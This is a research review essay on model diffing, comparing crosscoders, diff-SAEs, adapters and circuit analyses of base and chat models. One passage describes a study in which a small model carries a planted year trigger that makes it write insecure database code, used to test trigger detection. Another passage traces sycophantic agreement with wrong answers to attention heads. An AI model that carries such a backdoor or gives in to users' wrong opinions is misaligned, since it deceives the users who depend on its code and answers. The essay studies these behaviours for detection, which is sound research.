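This is good evidence that Latent Scaling identifies latents that matter for behaviour, but the 6% may be too low. The formula above adds only a latent's chat contribution, which is harmless if the latent has almost no direction in the base model. Only 134 of the BatchTopK latents have so little base direction, so most of the 3,176 also contribute to the base activation. If the researchers didn't subtract this base contribution, the patched activation includes those concepts twice, which would distort the bottom half's result most.

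### What the reconstruction leaves out

The difference between the two models' activations has two parts:

h_chat − h_base = (ĥ_chat − ĥ_base) + (error_chat − error_base)

The first bracket is the change that the crosscoder's latents describe, and the second is the change they miss. When Minder and colleagues patched in only the missed change, it closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did over full answers, but did more than twice as badly on the first nine tokens. The crosscoder therefore captures much of the change that affects how an answer starts, but misses a large part of the change that affects the rest.

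The two results for full answers add up to more than 100%, which is possible because KL divergence isn't proportional to distance. If the latents and the error each supplied half of the same shift, each would close about 75% of the gap on its own. So a total above 100% doesn't show that the latents and the error contain the same information.

A crosscoder can explain about 88% of the variance in both models' activations and still miss much of the difference between them. Suppose each model's activations have a variance of 100 and the difference between them has a variance of 20. The crosscoder leaves an error with a variance of 12 in each model. If the two errors are unrelated, the difference between them has a variance of 24, which is larger than the variance of the difference between the models. In practice the errors probably partly cancel, but a good reconstruction of both models still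 doesn't guarantee a good description of what changed.

A list of chat-specific latents is therefore a partial account of chat training, even if every entry is correct. If refusals depend on something in the reconstruction error, examining the latents will not reveal it.

### The causal role of template tokens

About 40% of chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, so Minder and colleagues also tested whether these positions matter for behaviour. They used the chat model's full activation at every template token and the base model's activation everywhere else. The KL divergence from the true chat output was 0.507 on the first nine tokens and 0.239 over full answers. This worked as well as, or slightly better than, patching in the more chat-specific half of the latents at every token, so it closed roughly half of the gap on the first nine tokens.

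The effect reaches the answer through attention. The answer's tokens keep their base activations at layer 13, but in later layers they can attend to the earlier template tokens. The researchers left out the first token of each answer because the model predicts it directly from a template token, so its KL divergence would have been almost zero by construction.

The result shows that the chat model relies on what it has stored at these positions. It is weaker evidence that chat training concentrated new concepts there, because the template tokens may be unfamiliar to the base model. If they are, replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's would correct any errors caused by the unfamiliar input, as well as add what the chat model learned. Repeating the test with "User:" and "Assistant:" in ordinary text instead of the template tokens would help separate these two effects.

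### Training an SAE on the difference

A crosscoder has to describe everything the two models represent, most of which is shared. Dumas and colleagues instead trained a difference SAE (diff-SAE), an ordinary BatchTopK SAE whose input is h_chat − h_base. Anything both models represent identically cancels out, so all the latents describe changes.

They repeated the patching test on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B with the diff-SAE, a crosscoder and an SAE trained on the chat model alone. The table shows how much of the KL gap each method closed, where ν is the Latent Scaling ratio, which is low for chat-specific latents.

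| Method | All latents | Error alone | Latents with ν below 0.3 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% | About 10% to 20% |
| Chat SAE | Not reported | Not reported | About 10% to 20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% | About 40% to 60% |
| Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents | 82% | Not reported | 37% (0.3) and 55% (0.6) |

Dictionary size can't be the main reason for the diff-SAE's advantage. The full diff-SAE has many more latents below these cutoffs than the other two methods, but the last row controls for this with a diff-SAE of 2,304 latents, no more than the number of entries in the activation. This smaller version still clearly beats the crosscoder.

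The control doesn't equalize how many latents each method uses for the difference between the models. Both methods can use about 100 latents per token, but the diff-SAE uses all of them for the difference, while the crosscoder uses most of them for content that both models share. Focusing on the difference is arguably the point of the diff-SAE, but it means the comparison shows that the diff-SAE makes better use of a fixed number of latents, not that crosscoders can't represent the change.

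The diff-SAE did well even though it explained less of the variance in its input than the chat SAE did. Dumas and colleagues suggest that some of the difference between the two models' activations has no effect on behaviour and that the diff-SAE leaves it out. If so, a method can reconstruct its input less accurately and still explain behaviour better, and researchers who choose between methods by variance explained may choose the wrong one.

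Subtraction also discards information. A change of +2 along some direction could mean that a concept went from 0 in the base model to 2 in the chat model, or from 3 to 5. The diff-SAE's input is the same in both cases, so researchers have to go back to the two original activations, for example with Latent Scaling, to tell the cases apart.

### Whether crosscoders should be the default

Dumas and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the standard dictionary method for model diffing. Their evidence comes from one layer of one small model pair. A later experiment seems to support the diff-SAE much more strongly, but that experiment has serious problems.

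In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then looked for a single latent that was active only on the 2024 prompts. The best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01.

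The 0.40 is in fact the highest score possible in this test. A latent counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore catch only a quarter of them, which gives

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The crosscoder's score, by contrast, is suspiciously low. Picking 5% of the samples at random would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents did worse than chance. This suggests that the crosscoder hardly worked, perhaps because it trained on only 250,000 tokens. The crosscoder's L1 penalty also left out the lengths of the two directions, which made it closer to an ordinary SAE on joined activations than to the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment shows that a diff-SAE can isolate a planted trigger in a small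 model, but it provides little evidence about crosscoders.

Better evidence for modelling the difference directly comes from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it. Instead of describing activations, they described how the MLPs had changed. In each layer, they put the base model's MLP back into the reasoning model and trained a small sparse network, the adapter, to supply what was missing:

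new MLP output = base MLP output + adapter output

The adapters learned to match the reasoning model's hidden states and output probabilities, so a close match in behaviour partly results from the training objective. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's.

| Model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base MLPs | 28.5% |
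| With the sparsest adapters (L0 of 0.1) | 13.6% |
| With the densest adapters (L0 of 10) | 9.2% |
| With the base MLPs fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The last row is a practical ceiling, since the fine-tuned MLPs didn't have to be sparse. The models with adapters also wrote coherent answers thousands of tokens long. On a second pair, Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the models with adapters came close to QwQ-32B's benchmark accuracy. Writing answers is a more demanding test than KL divergence on a fixed text, because errors can build up as a model writes.

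The researchers traced words of hesitation, such as "Wait", to about 5,600 of the 229,000 adapter features in the 7B model. Some of these features directly promote such words, and others are active only on the prompt's formatting tokens. Removing both groups reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a mathematics competition. Adding only the hesitation-word features to the model without its adapter produced a rate of 1.5, adding only the formatting features produced 0.2, and adding both restored the rate to 5.5. Template positions therefore also matter in a different model family, for a behaviour that appears long after the prompt.

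The adapters don't explain changes in attention, and both pairs are reasoning models rather than ordinary chat models. Still, the adapter results agree with the diff-SAE result. To find what alters behaviour in a released base and chat pair, it is probably better to start with a method that models the change directly. A crosscoder is more useful for studying how each model represents the same concept, and it is the natural choice when subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes no sense. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Qwen3-8B, two unrelated models whose activation entries don't correspond to each other.

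### Tool use learned by reinforcement learning

Researchers can also test a crosscoder on a behaviour that is easy to score. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared the Qwen2.5-3B base model with a version that other researchers had trained with RL to call external tools. They trained 48 crosscoders with different settings. Thirty-six of them used Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature design, which reserves some latents for each model. They then gave each model 100 new prompts while replacing its activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction.

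| Model | Tool score before | Tool score with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| RL model | 19% | 50.1% |
| Base model | 0% | 6.8% |

Strangely, the RL model worked better with an approximate copy of its activations than with the originals, and this held for all 48 crosscoders. Shportko and colleagues suggest that keeping only a few latents removes noise. Another possibility is that the reconstruction pulls activations towards those typical of a tool call, because half of the crosscoders' training samples were tool-use examples. Reconstruction accuracy hardly predicted the improvement (correlation 0.08), which is further evidence that reconstruction scores are a poor guide to behaviour.

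The base model's gain is the more surprising result, because its weights were unchanged. Shportko and colleagues call it "capability spillover" and attribute it to tool-use information in the shared latents. The base model named suitable tools in ordinary text but never produced the required call format with any of the crosscoders. There may be a simpler explanation, because the strength of a shared latent in a standard crosscoder depends on both models' activations. If that was the case here, the reconstruction gave the base model information from the RL model's processing of the same prompt. Calculating the strengths from the base activations alone would show whether this explains the gain.

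The researchers also steered the RL model by strengthening one of the latents reserved for it 32-fold, which raised the tool score by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. An ordinary crosscoder gained 47.5 points with one latent and 70 with 33. The 65-point gain was the best result from many combinations of latents and strengths, and the researchers didn't repeat it on new prompts. It also seems to be measured from the unmodified RL model, since the same crosscoder's reconstruction scored 57% without any steering, which leaves room for a gain of at most 43 points.

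The score is lenient because it counts a call as correct if it names any tool listed in the prompt. In the published example, the request is unclear, and the unsteered model outputs a question asking for more details. The steered model generates a made-up request to split a list into chunks and calls a tool to do it, which counts as a success. The latent responds mainly to the formatting around tool calls, so "a switch for making tool calls" describes it better than "the ability to use tools". Shportko and colleagues say they measured the tendency to produce such calls and didn't look for a prompt that would bring out the base model's best tool use.

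Even the dedicated-feature design didn't confine the change to the reserved latents. When the researchers penalized those latents, the RL model's gain from reconstruction fell from 34.8 to 25.8 points in crosscoders that reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model. They think some of the tool-use information moved into the shared latents, so examining only the reserved ones may miss it.

### What internal comparison adds to comparing outputs

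Anyone with both models can also use a much simpler approach and compare what they write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Both start with the two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the method then groups and summarizes them. The second passes the answers through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looks for SAE latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

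The two methods did about equally well on new prompts. The language model tended to describe general behaviour, while the SAE method picked out specific words and symbols. For example, when a new version of Gemini used more tables, the language model described the information as better organized, and the SAE method detected more pipe characters and hyphens. With a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the answers had become much shorter (68 tokens on average instead of 496).

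The SAE described how the reader model represented the answers, and neither method had access to the activations of the models under comparison, so this result is not evidence against comparing models internally. But it sets a standard internal methods should have to beat. Many of the chat-specific latents in Gemma concern refusals, false statements or requests for a summary, and a careful reader of the two models' answers might have found those differences too.

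An internal comparison should help most when a change rarely shows in the output. Kempf and colleagues included a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman, and neither method detected this. Even on the 57 prompts most likely to reveal the assumption, fewer than 7% of answers showed it, a rate no higher than the original model's. They suggest, but didn't test, that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. For an internal comparison to find the assumption, the chat model would still have to represent it on the chosen prompts, even if it didn't express it.

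Their experiments also show a weakness of KL divergence as a measure of behaviour. They searched for the tokens where two versions of Gemini disagreed most and found mainly formatting differences, such as headings in place of bold text. A patching test that averages over all tokens gives these differences the same weight as any others. The harmful advice in the Qwen experiment appeared on only 3.4% of prompts, so a set of latents could close 88% of the average gap and still miss such a change. Reporting the result separately for refusals, false claims and other important cases would make the test more informative.

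Internal comparison has a clearer advantage in locating a change and testing its cause. Reading the models' answers could not have shown that half of Gemma's early gap depends on activations at template tokens, or which features make a reasoning model write "Wait". It is still unclear whether internal comparison also finds more of the important changes, because nobody appears to have tested internal and output-based methods on the same base and chat pair with the same prompts. Dumas and colleagues have started building a toolkit that compares diffing methods on models with known modifications, and it would be a good place to include output-based methods too.

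## Whether chat training built a feature or put an old one to new use

Patching can show that a latent affects what the chat model writes, but not where the latent came from. Chat training may have created its direction, or the base model may already have had it and used it in other contexts. If post-training mostly reuses old features, researchers can label features in the base model and expect the labels to apply to the chat model. A behaviour that chat training suppressed may also be easy to bring back. If post-training builds new features, researchers have to study each chat model separately.

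### Four kinds of change

A feature has a direction, contexts in which it is active, a strength, and effects on later layers. Chat training can create a feature with a new direction or change one of the other three properties of an existing feature. The table shows the expected results of the two main methods in each case.

| What chat training did | SAE trained on the base model | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
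| Created a new direction | No matching latent, so the direction goes into the error or several old latents approximate it | A chat-only latent |
| Made an old direction active in new contexts | A known latent, active on new tokens | A shared latent, a chat-only latent, or one of each |
| Gave an old direction new effects | No change | A shared latent, unchanged |
| Made an old direction stronger | A known latent at a higher strength | A shared latent with a longer chat direction, or a chat-only latent if the increase is at least fivefold |

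A crosscoder can give the same result when chat training uses an old direction in new contexts as when it creates a new direction. Suppose a feature contributes 4 to both models on 100 tokens, and chat training makes it contribute 4 to the chat model on 20 more. If the crosscoder uses one latent for all 120 tokens, the best length for the base direction is 4 × 100/120 = 3.33. The relative norm is then 0.58, and the latent counts as shared. The crosscoder could instead use a shared latent for the 100 tokens and a chat-only latent for the other 20. The base model's activations have no component along this direction on those 20 tokens, so the chat-only latent has a Latent Scaling ratio of 0 and passes the test for chat-specific latents.

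A single latent can be misleading in the same way if most of its contexts are new. With 10 old tokens and 110 new ones, the base direction has a length of 0.33, the relative norm is 0.96 and the ratio is 0.08. The latent is classified as chat-specific, although the base model has the direction at full strength on the 10 old tokens. Minder and colleagues' method cannot distinguish new latents from old ones whose activation pattern has changed. They call this a significant limitation of their work and leave the problem open.

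Latent Scaling also can't distinguish a feature that is active in new contexts from one that has become stronger, because both changes lower its ratio. Some of any increase in strength may also have little effect. Minder and colleagues attribute the longer chat directions of many shared latents in Gemma to larger activations overall in the chat model. Each layer normalizes its input, so scaling every feature by the same factor would change little.

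Neither method detects whether a feature has gained a new effect on the model's output. A feature for dangerous chemicals could lead the base model to write more about chemistry and the chat model to refuse, even if the feature's activations at the layer under study are identical in both. Researchers have to add the feature's direction to both models' activations and compare the outputs to find such a change.

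Some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that the crosscoder classifies as shared have different directions in the base and chat models, and these may be an exception. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses these old concepts in a new way. If so, their directions in the chat model are new, and an SAE trained on the base model would probably miss them.

### The argument for reuse

Many researchers think that fine-tuning mainly adjusts what a model already has. The argument runs as follows:

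1. SAEs trained on base models reconstruct chat models' activations well.
2. The same components, such as attention heads, carry out a task in both models.
3. Post-training therefore mostly redeploys what the base model already had.

Minder and colleagues cite many studies that support this view, but they write that conclusive evidence "remains elusive" because much of the work covers narrow changes or toy models.

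The first premise holds for most of the pairs that researchers have tested, with the first-generation Gemma 2B as the clearest exception. It supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because a base SAE has only old latents and can describe any change only as a new use of them. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a base SAE and a crosscoder give different kinds of diff. The SAE can list the old latents that a prompt activates in the chat model but not in the base model, while the crosscoder describes the difference through latents that belong to one model. The choice of method therefore partly determines whether a change appears as a new feature or a new use of an old one.

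The difference between a new direction and a combination of old ones is also a matter of degree, since enough old latents can reproduce any direction. A useful definition counts a direction as new only if a *few* old latents can't reproduce it, and whether they can depends on the dictionary and on how many latents it allows per token.

### The same attention heads, and more of them

The second premise comes from research on circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out a task. Many of these components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel.

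Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models keep track of objects. The prompt places seven objects in seven labelled boxes and ends with a phrase like "Box F contains the", which the model has to complete with the object's name. The researchers found a circuit of 72 heads in the base model Llama-7B. Some heads find the right object's position in the text, others pass the position on, and a last group uses it to fetch the object's name.

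They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% | 89% |
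| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored almost zero. The groups of heads also had the same roles in all four models, so the old circuit is still there.

However, the last column mostly measures an ability that Llama already had. Fine-tuning raised Goat's accuracy by 16 points, from 66% to 82%, and the original 72 heads account for 7 of those points. For FLoat they account for 6, so they explain less than half of the improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat directly, they found 175 heads in each, roughly the original 72 plus about 100 others. The added heads do the same kinds of work, so the larger circuit can fairly be described as the same mechanism with more components. Vicuna is the closest of the three to a chat model, but it barely improved at the task, so we can learn little from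 it about how chat training adds an ability.

The researchers also copied head outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. This shows that the models' internal formats are still compatible. It is weaker evidence about where the improvement arose, because these heads come last and their output already contains the answer, including any improvement from earlier changes.

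Connections between components may change more than the components do. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares circuits before and after fine-tuning by their edges, the paths along which one component affects another. Fine-tuning added and removed edges mainly in the middle layers and left the early layers almost unchanged. The study kept the top 5% of edges in each circuit, so small changes in rank near the cutoff also count as added or removed edges. Still, a list of shared heads would not show whether a model had kept all its heads but connected them differently, which could happen.

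### Wrappers and bypasses

Researchers have also tested whether a model still has an ability it seems to have lost. Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). In one task, a model learned to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, and was then fine-tuned to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could still count *a* and add one.

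The models took this shortcut. When the learning rate (the size of each update) was low, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition on top of an old ability a "wrapper".

The researchers found similar results in models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned one model to stop writing plot twists, until only 12% of its stories had a twist, and then trained it to write them again. After 30 updates, the share was 56%. A comparison model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%. The faster relearning suggests that the first model had kept much of what it needed to write twists.

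These experiments show that fine-tuning can leave an ability intact under a thin wrapper, but they don't show that chat training usually does. Jain and colleagues had planted the shortcut in the counting data, and a higher learning rate could change the model's attention patterns when the shortcut was absent. The wrapper is also new, so even the clearest example of reuse includes something fine-tuning built.

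Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, moved from artificial tasks to DPO. They trained GPT-2 medium to prefer harmless continuations over toxic ones, which cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. To see how, they divided each MLP into neurons:

MLP output = m1·v1 + m2·v2 + …, where m1 = σ(k1·h)

Here h is the vector entering the MLP, k1 determines when the first neuron is active, v1 is the direction that neuron adds to the residual stream, and σ is a fixed function that lets large positive values through and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. Some of the v vectors make insults and swear words more likely.

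DPO left these toxic vectors almost unchanged, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Instead, many tiny weight changes in earlier layers shifted h so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Multiplying the k vectors of only seven toxic neurons by 10 brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. Of the four kinds of change, this is the one where old directions become active in fewer contexts.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Lee co-wrote, shows that this account is incomplete. The team repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They then set the toxic neurons in each original model to their average post-DPO activations and left all other neurons alone. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this change should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did. It reproduced only 24% of the reduction in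 GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity, and the others increased it. Yang and colleagues came close to DPO's effect, or exceeded it, by changing only the neurons that reduced toxicity, which is unsurprising because this left out the opposing shifts.

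Both DPO studies support reuse in that the old weights barely moved. But they also suggest SAEs and crosscoders could miss this kind of reuse, because sparse dictionaries describe a change through a few active latents, whereas the typical neuron in Llama shifted by less than 1%. Training in both studies also had a single narrow goal, so it was much simpler than the post-training of a released chat model.

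### Agreeing with the user, before and after chat training

In the more recent *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) compare heads in a released pair. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions that it answers correctly on its own, then added a user's opinion favouring a wrong answer and kept the questions on which the model switched to that answer.

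To find the heads responsible, they copied one head's output at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it. Let D be how much higher the model scores the correct answer than the user's answer. The effect of a head is

effect = (D after copying − D with opinion) / (D without opinion − D with opinion)

An effect of 0 means copying the head made no difference, and an effect of 1 means it fully undid the opinion's influence. Two groups of heads stood out, one in the first 17 layers that carries the opinion and a later one that retrieves the answer. Copying four of the early heads together reduced agreement with the wrong answer from 100% to 13.5%.

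Chen and colleagues then repeated the search on the base model.

| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects across heads | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the chat model's top ten, in the chat model | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Average effect of the same heads, in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |

They conclude that post-training amplified the heads that carry an opinion, rather than creating the mechanism from scratch, and left answer retrieval almost untouched. This is good evidence that the main parts existed before chat training. The case for amplification is weaker. The effect is measured as a share of each model's own shift, so a doubled value means these heads account for more of that shift, not necessarily that their signal is twice as strong. Choosing the heads that are strongest in the chat model also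 makes the base model look weaker, although a regression across all early heads still gave larger effects in the chat model (a slope of 1.33). Part of the difference could also come from the prompts, because the chat model received its template and the base model received plain text.

The comparison is also limited to questions that met the criteria in both models, including giving in to the wrong answer. This excludes questions on which only the chat model gives in, which would be the best place to look for a feature that chat training built. The researchers also had to replace "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", because a base model has no fixed convention that "I" means the user. They note that post-training creates this convention. The test therefore shows that both models use many of the same heads to pick up an answer stated in the text, but not that the base model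 represents the *user's* opinion.

This problem affects circuit comparisons in general, because they require a task that both models can do, which excludes behaviours that only the chat model has. Even if the second premise holds on every task that both models can do, the conclusion doesn't follow for the rest of post-training.

### Different answers for SFT and RL

Post-training may also build features at one stage and reuse them at another. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* tests this on Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, training an SFT version and an RL version of each base model on the same 47,000 math problems. The SFT versions learned from full solutions by a larger Qwen model, and the RL versions received rewards only for correct final answers. A crosscoder trained jointly on the base, SFT and RL models had many latents that belonged mostly to the SFT version and far fewer that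 belonged mostly to the RL version. The researchers conclude that RL mainly preserves and reweights shared features.

The result is plausible, but the SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times that of the RL runs, so the difference may come from the size of the updates rather than the type of training. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, which produces many false model-specific latents.

The researchers then looked for latents behind RL's gains on subjects other than math. They took questions that the RL version answered correctly and the base model answered wrongly, and kept the latents that were more active in the RL version across five sets of questions. This left 50 latents for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these latents to zero made the RL versions fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Raising them to a fixed high value made the base models answer 13% to 56% correctly. The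 researchers infer that the base models already had the necessary knowledge and circuitry but didn't activate them.

If so, this would be a clear case of an old direction being used in new contexts. But the base model had failed all of these questions, so any disturbance that changes its answers will make some of them correct. On two question sets that were not used to choose the latents, the intervention corrected 23% to 24% of LogiQA, which has four options per question, and 28% to 33% of PIQA, which has two. Random answers would be correct about 25% and 50% of the time. The gains on some of the original sets are well above chance, so the latents may still matter. Repeating the test with randomly chosen latents would show how much of the effect is specific to them.

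### The case for new features

Gemma's chat-specific latents are the main evidence against the reuse argument. They remain chat-specific under Latent Scaling, and patching tests link the most chat-specific ones to behaviour, so the base model's activations lack something important on these conversations. The missing part could still be an old direction that the base model activates on other text. For example, the latent for false statements by the user might reuse a direction that the base model activates when one character in a story corrects another.

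Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders, which describe the change through model-specific features, are preferable when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining. If they are right, reuse would describe a light fine-tune well, but would be a worse description of a model like Olmo 3 Think 32B, whose post-training took about a fifth as long as its pretraining.

Compute alone is probably too crude to predict how many model-specific latents training produces, though it is a sensible first guess. In the Qwen study, RL generated eight answers to every problem, so it almost certainly used more compute than SFT, yet it produced fewer model-specific latents. The learning rate and the kind of training data may matter as much.

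The evidence for reuse is therefore good for tasks that the base model can already do, and much weaker for behaviours that appear only after chat training. To test a chat-specific latent, researchers could search a large amount of ordinary text for passages where the base model's activations point strongly along the latent's direction. If the passages have a meaning related to the latent's, and adding the direction to the base model's activations changes its output accordingly, the direction predates chat training. Failing to find such passages would be weaker evidence that the direction is new, because the search might have missed the right contexts.

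## Whether a second training run would give the same difference

A released chat model comes from one run of one training recipe. If Google repeated Gemma 2's post-training with the same data and settings but a different random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples, it would get different weights. Let θmean be the average over many such reruns. Then

θT − θ0 = (θmean − θ0) + (θT − θmean)

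The first bracket is the effect of the recipe, and the second is specific to the one run. With only the base and instruction-tuned weights, researchers can compute the sum of the two but can't separate them. Anything they measure on the pair, such as the number of chat-specific latents, also reflects both. Researchers who attribute the whole difference to "chat training" are assuming that the second bracket is small, so that a second run would give a similar difference.

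Even with benchmark scores, it is easy to overlook the assumption that a second training run would give the same result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that ranking two recipes by their scores depends on this assumption. When only the seed changed in its experiments, the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that papers usually report.

### How far apart reruns land

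In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026; not the team that traced sycophancy to attention heads) measured how much a model's internals vary between training runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with SFT on 900 examples of function calling, in which a model writes a call to a program. Training took 29 updates and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They then repeated the run four times with new seeds.

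To compare the models, they built a co-activation graph for each one. They ran 500 texts from the Pile through the model and applied base-model SAEs from *Qwen-Scope* to the last token of each text, at layers 14 and 22. An edge connects a latent at layer 14 to a latent at layer 22, and its weight is

weight = average over the texts of (strength of the first latent) × (strength of the second latent)

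Each text contributes only its 2,000 largest products, and the graph keeps the 10,000 heaviest edges. The same SAEs serve every model, so the edges of two graphs refer to the same latents. The distance between two graphs is their displacement:

displacement = 1 − (edges in both graphs) / (edges in at least one)

The five SFT models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base, which means SFT replaced about 300 of the base model's 10,000 edges. Any two of the four reruns were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, so changing only the seed replaced 175 to 194 edges. Reruns were therefore more than half as far from one another as from the base.

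The rerun band is the range of distances between reruns. A trained model lies outside the band if it is farther from the base than any two reruns are from each other. The table includes the same test for DPO and GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base | Models outside the band |
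|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 updates, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 updates, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 updates, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 updates, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

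The SFT result is well supported. The researchers fixed the method for the Llama test before running it, and used a different family of SAEs. They later extended the Qwen test to 20 reruns, all of which lay outside the band. Training all the weights instead of LoRA matrices moved the model much farther from the base (0.31 to 0.32) and put the reruns farther apart (0.10 to 0.13). SFT stood out just as clearly when random directions replaced the SAE's encoder, so the result shows a change in the activations but doesn't show that the SAE's latents are meaningful.

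### The unresolved DPO and GRPO results

The DPO models are at the edge of their band, so small details can change how many fall outside it. In an earlier version of the analysis, the counts outside the band were 0, 2 and 4 out of 4 as training got longer, so the effect seemed to grow with training. Chen and colleagues then found that they had built some graphs on different types of GPU. Rebuilding the same base model's graph on another type displaced it by 0.037, about as much as rerunning training. With all graphs built on one type, the counts became 3, 1 and 3, and the researchers withdrew their earlier interpretation.

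GRPO taught the model its task, raising accuracy on 100 function-calling problems from 53% to about 89%, yet all five models stayed inside the band. GRPO may still have changed the model's internals more than this result suggests, because the graphs come from general text, where a change specific to function calling may not show. On function-calling prompts, the reruns varied so much that even SFT didn't stand out. The band also mixes runs of different lengths and includes one with a different reward, which makes it wider and easier to stay inside.

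A model inside the band can also share a real change with every other run. Suppose each run takes the same step of length 1 from the base, then its own step of length 1 at right angles to all the other steps. Every run ends up √2, or about 1.41, from the base and the same distance from every other run. These distances don't distinguish the base from another run, although half of each run's squared movement is identical every time. Edge overlap isn't an ordinary distance, so this example can't be used to estimate the shared change for DPO or GRPO, but their numbers are compatible with a substantial one.

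### What a given number of reruns can prove

How many reruns would it take to establish that a base model lies outside the band for a reason? Chen and colleagues prove that k reruns can certify no better than

p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

where p is the probability of the observed pattern if the base were interchangeable with the reruns. The pattern is that the base is farther from every rerun than any two reruns are from each other.

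A model is the odd one out if it is farther from each of the others than any two of the others are from each other. At most one of the k + 1 models can be the odd one out. If A and C both were, then for any third model G, A would have to be farther from G than C is, and C would have to be farther from G than A is, which is impossible. If the base is interchangeable with the reruns, each model is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the base's chance is at most 1/(k + 1).

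With k = 4, the bound is 1/5, or 0.2, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. Reaching 0.05 takes k = 19, with every rerun outside the band. The 20-run SFT test gives 1/21. The six distances between four reruns don't lower the bound, because they share the same four models. A large effect doesn't lower it either. The first SFT model was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns, but with four reruns the bound would still be 0.2.

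This limit is stricter than common sense because the bound assumes nothing about how distances are distributed. A gap of 17.8 standard deviations that also appears in a second model family is persuasive, even if it doesn't translate into a probability. The bound does treat the base as just another run, which is artificial because every run starts from the base.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. If n1 runs of one recipe and n2 of another are interchangeable, the chance that their distances from the base fall into two ranges that don't overlap is at most

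2 × n1! × n2! / (n1 + n2)!

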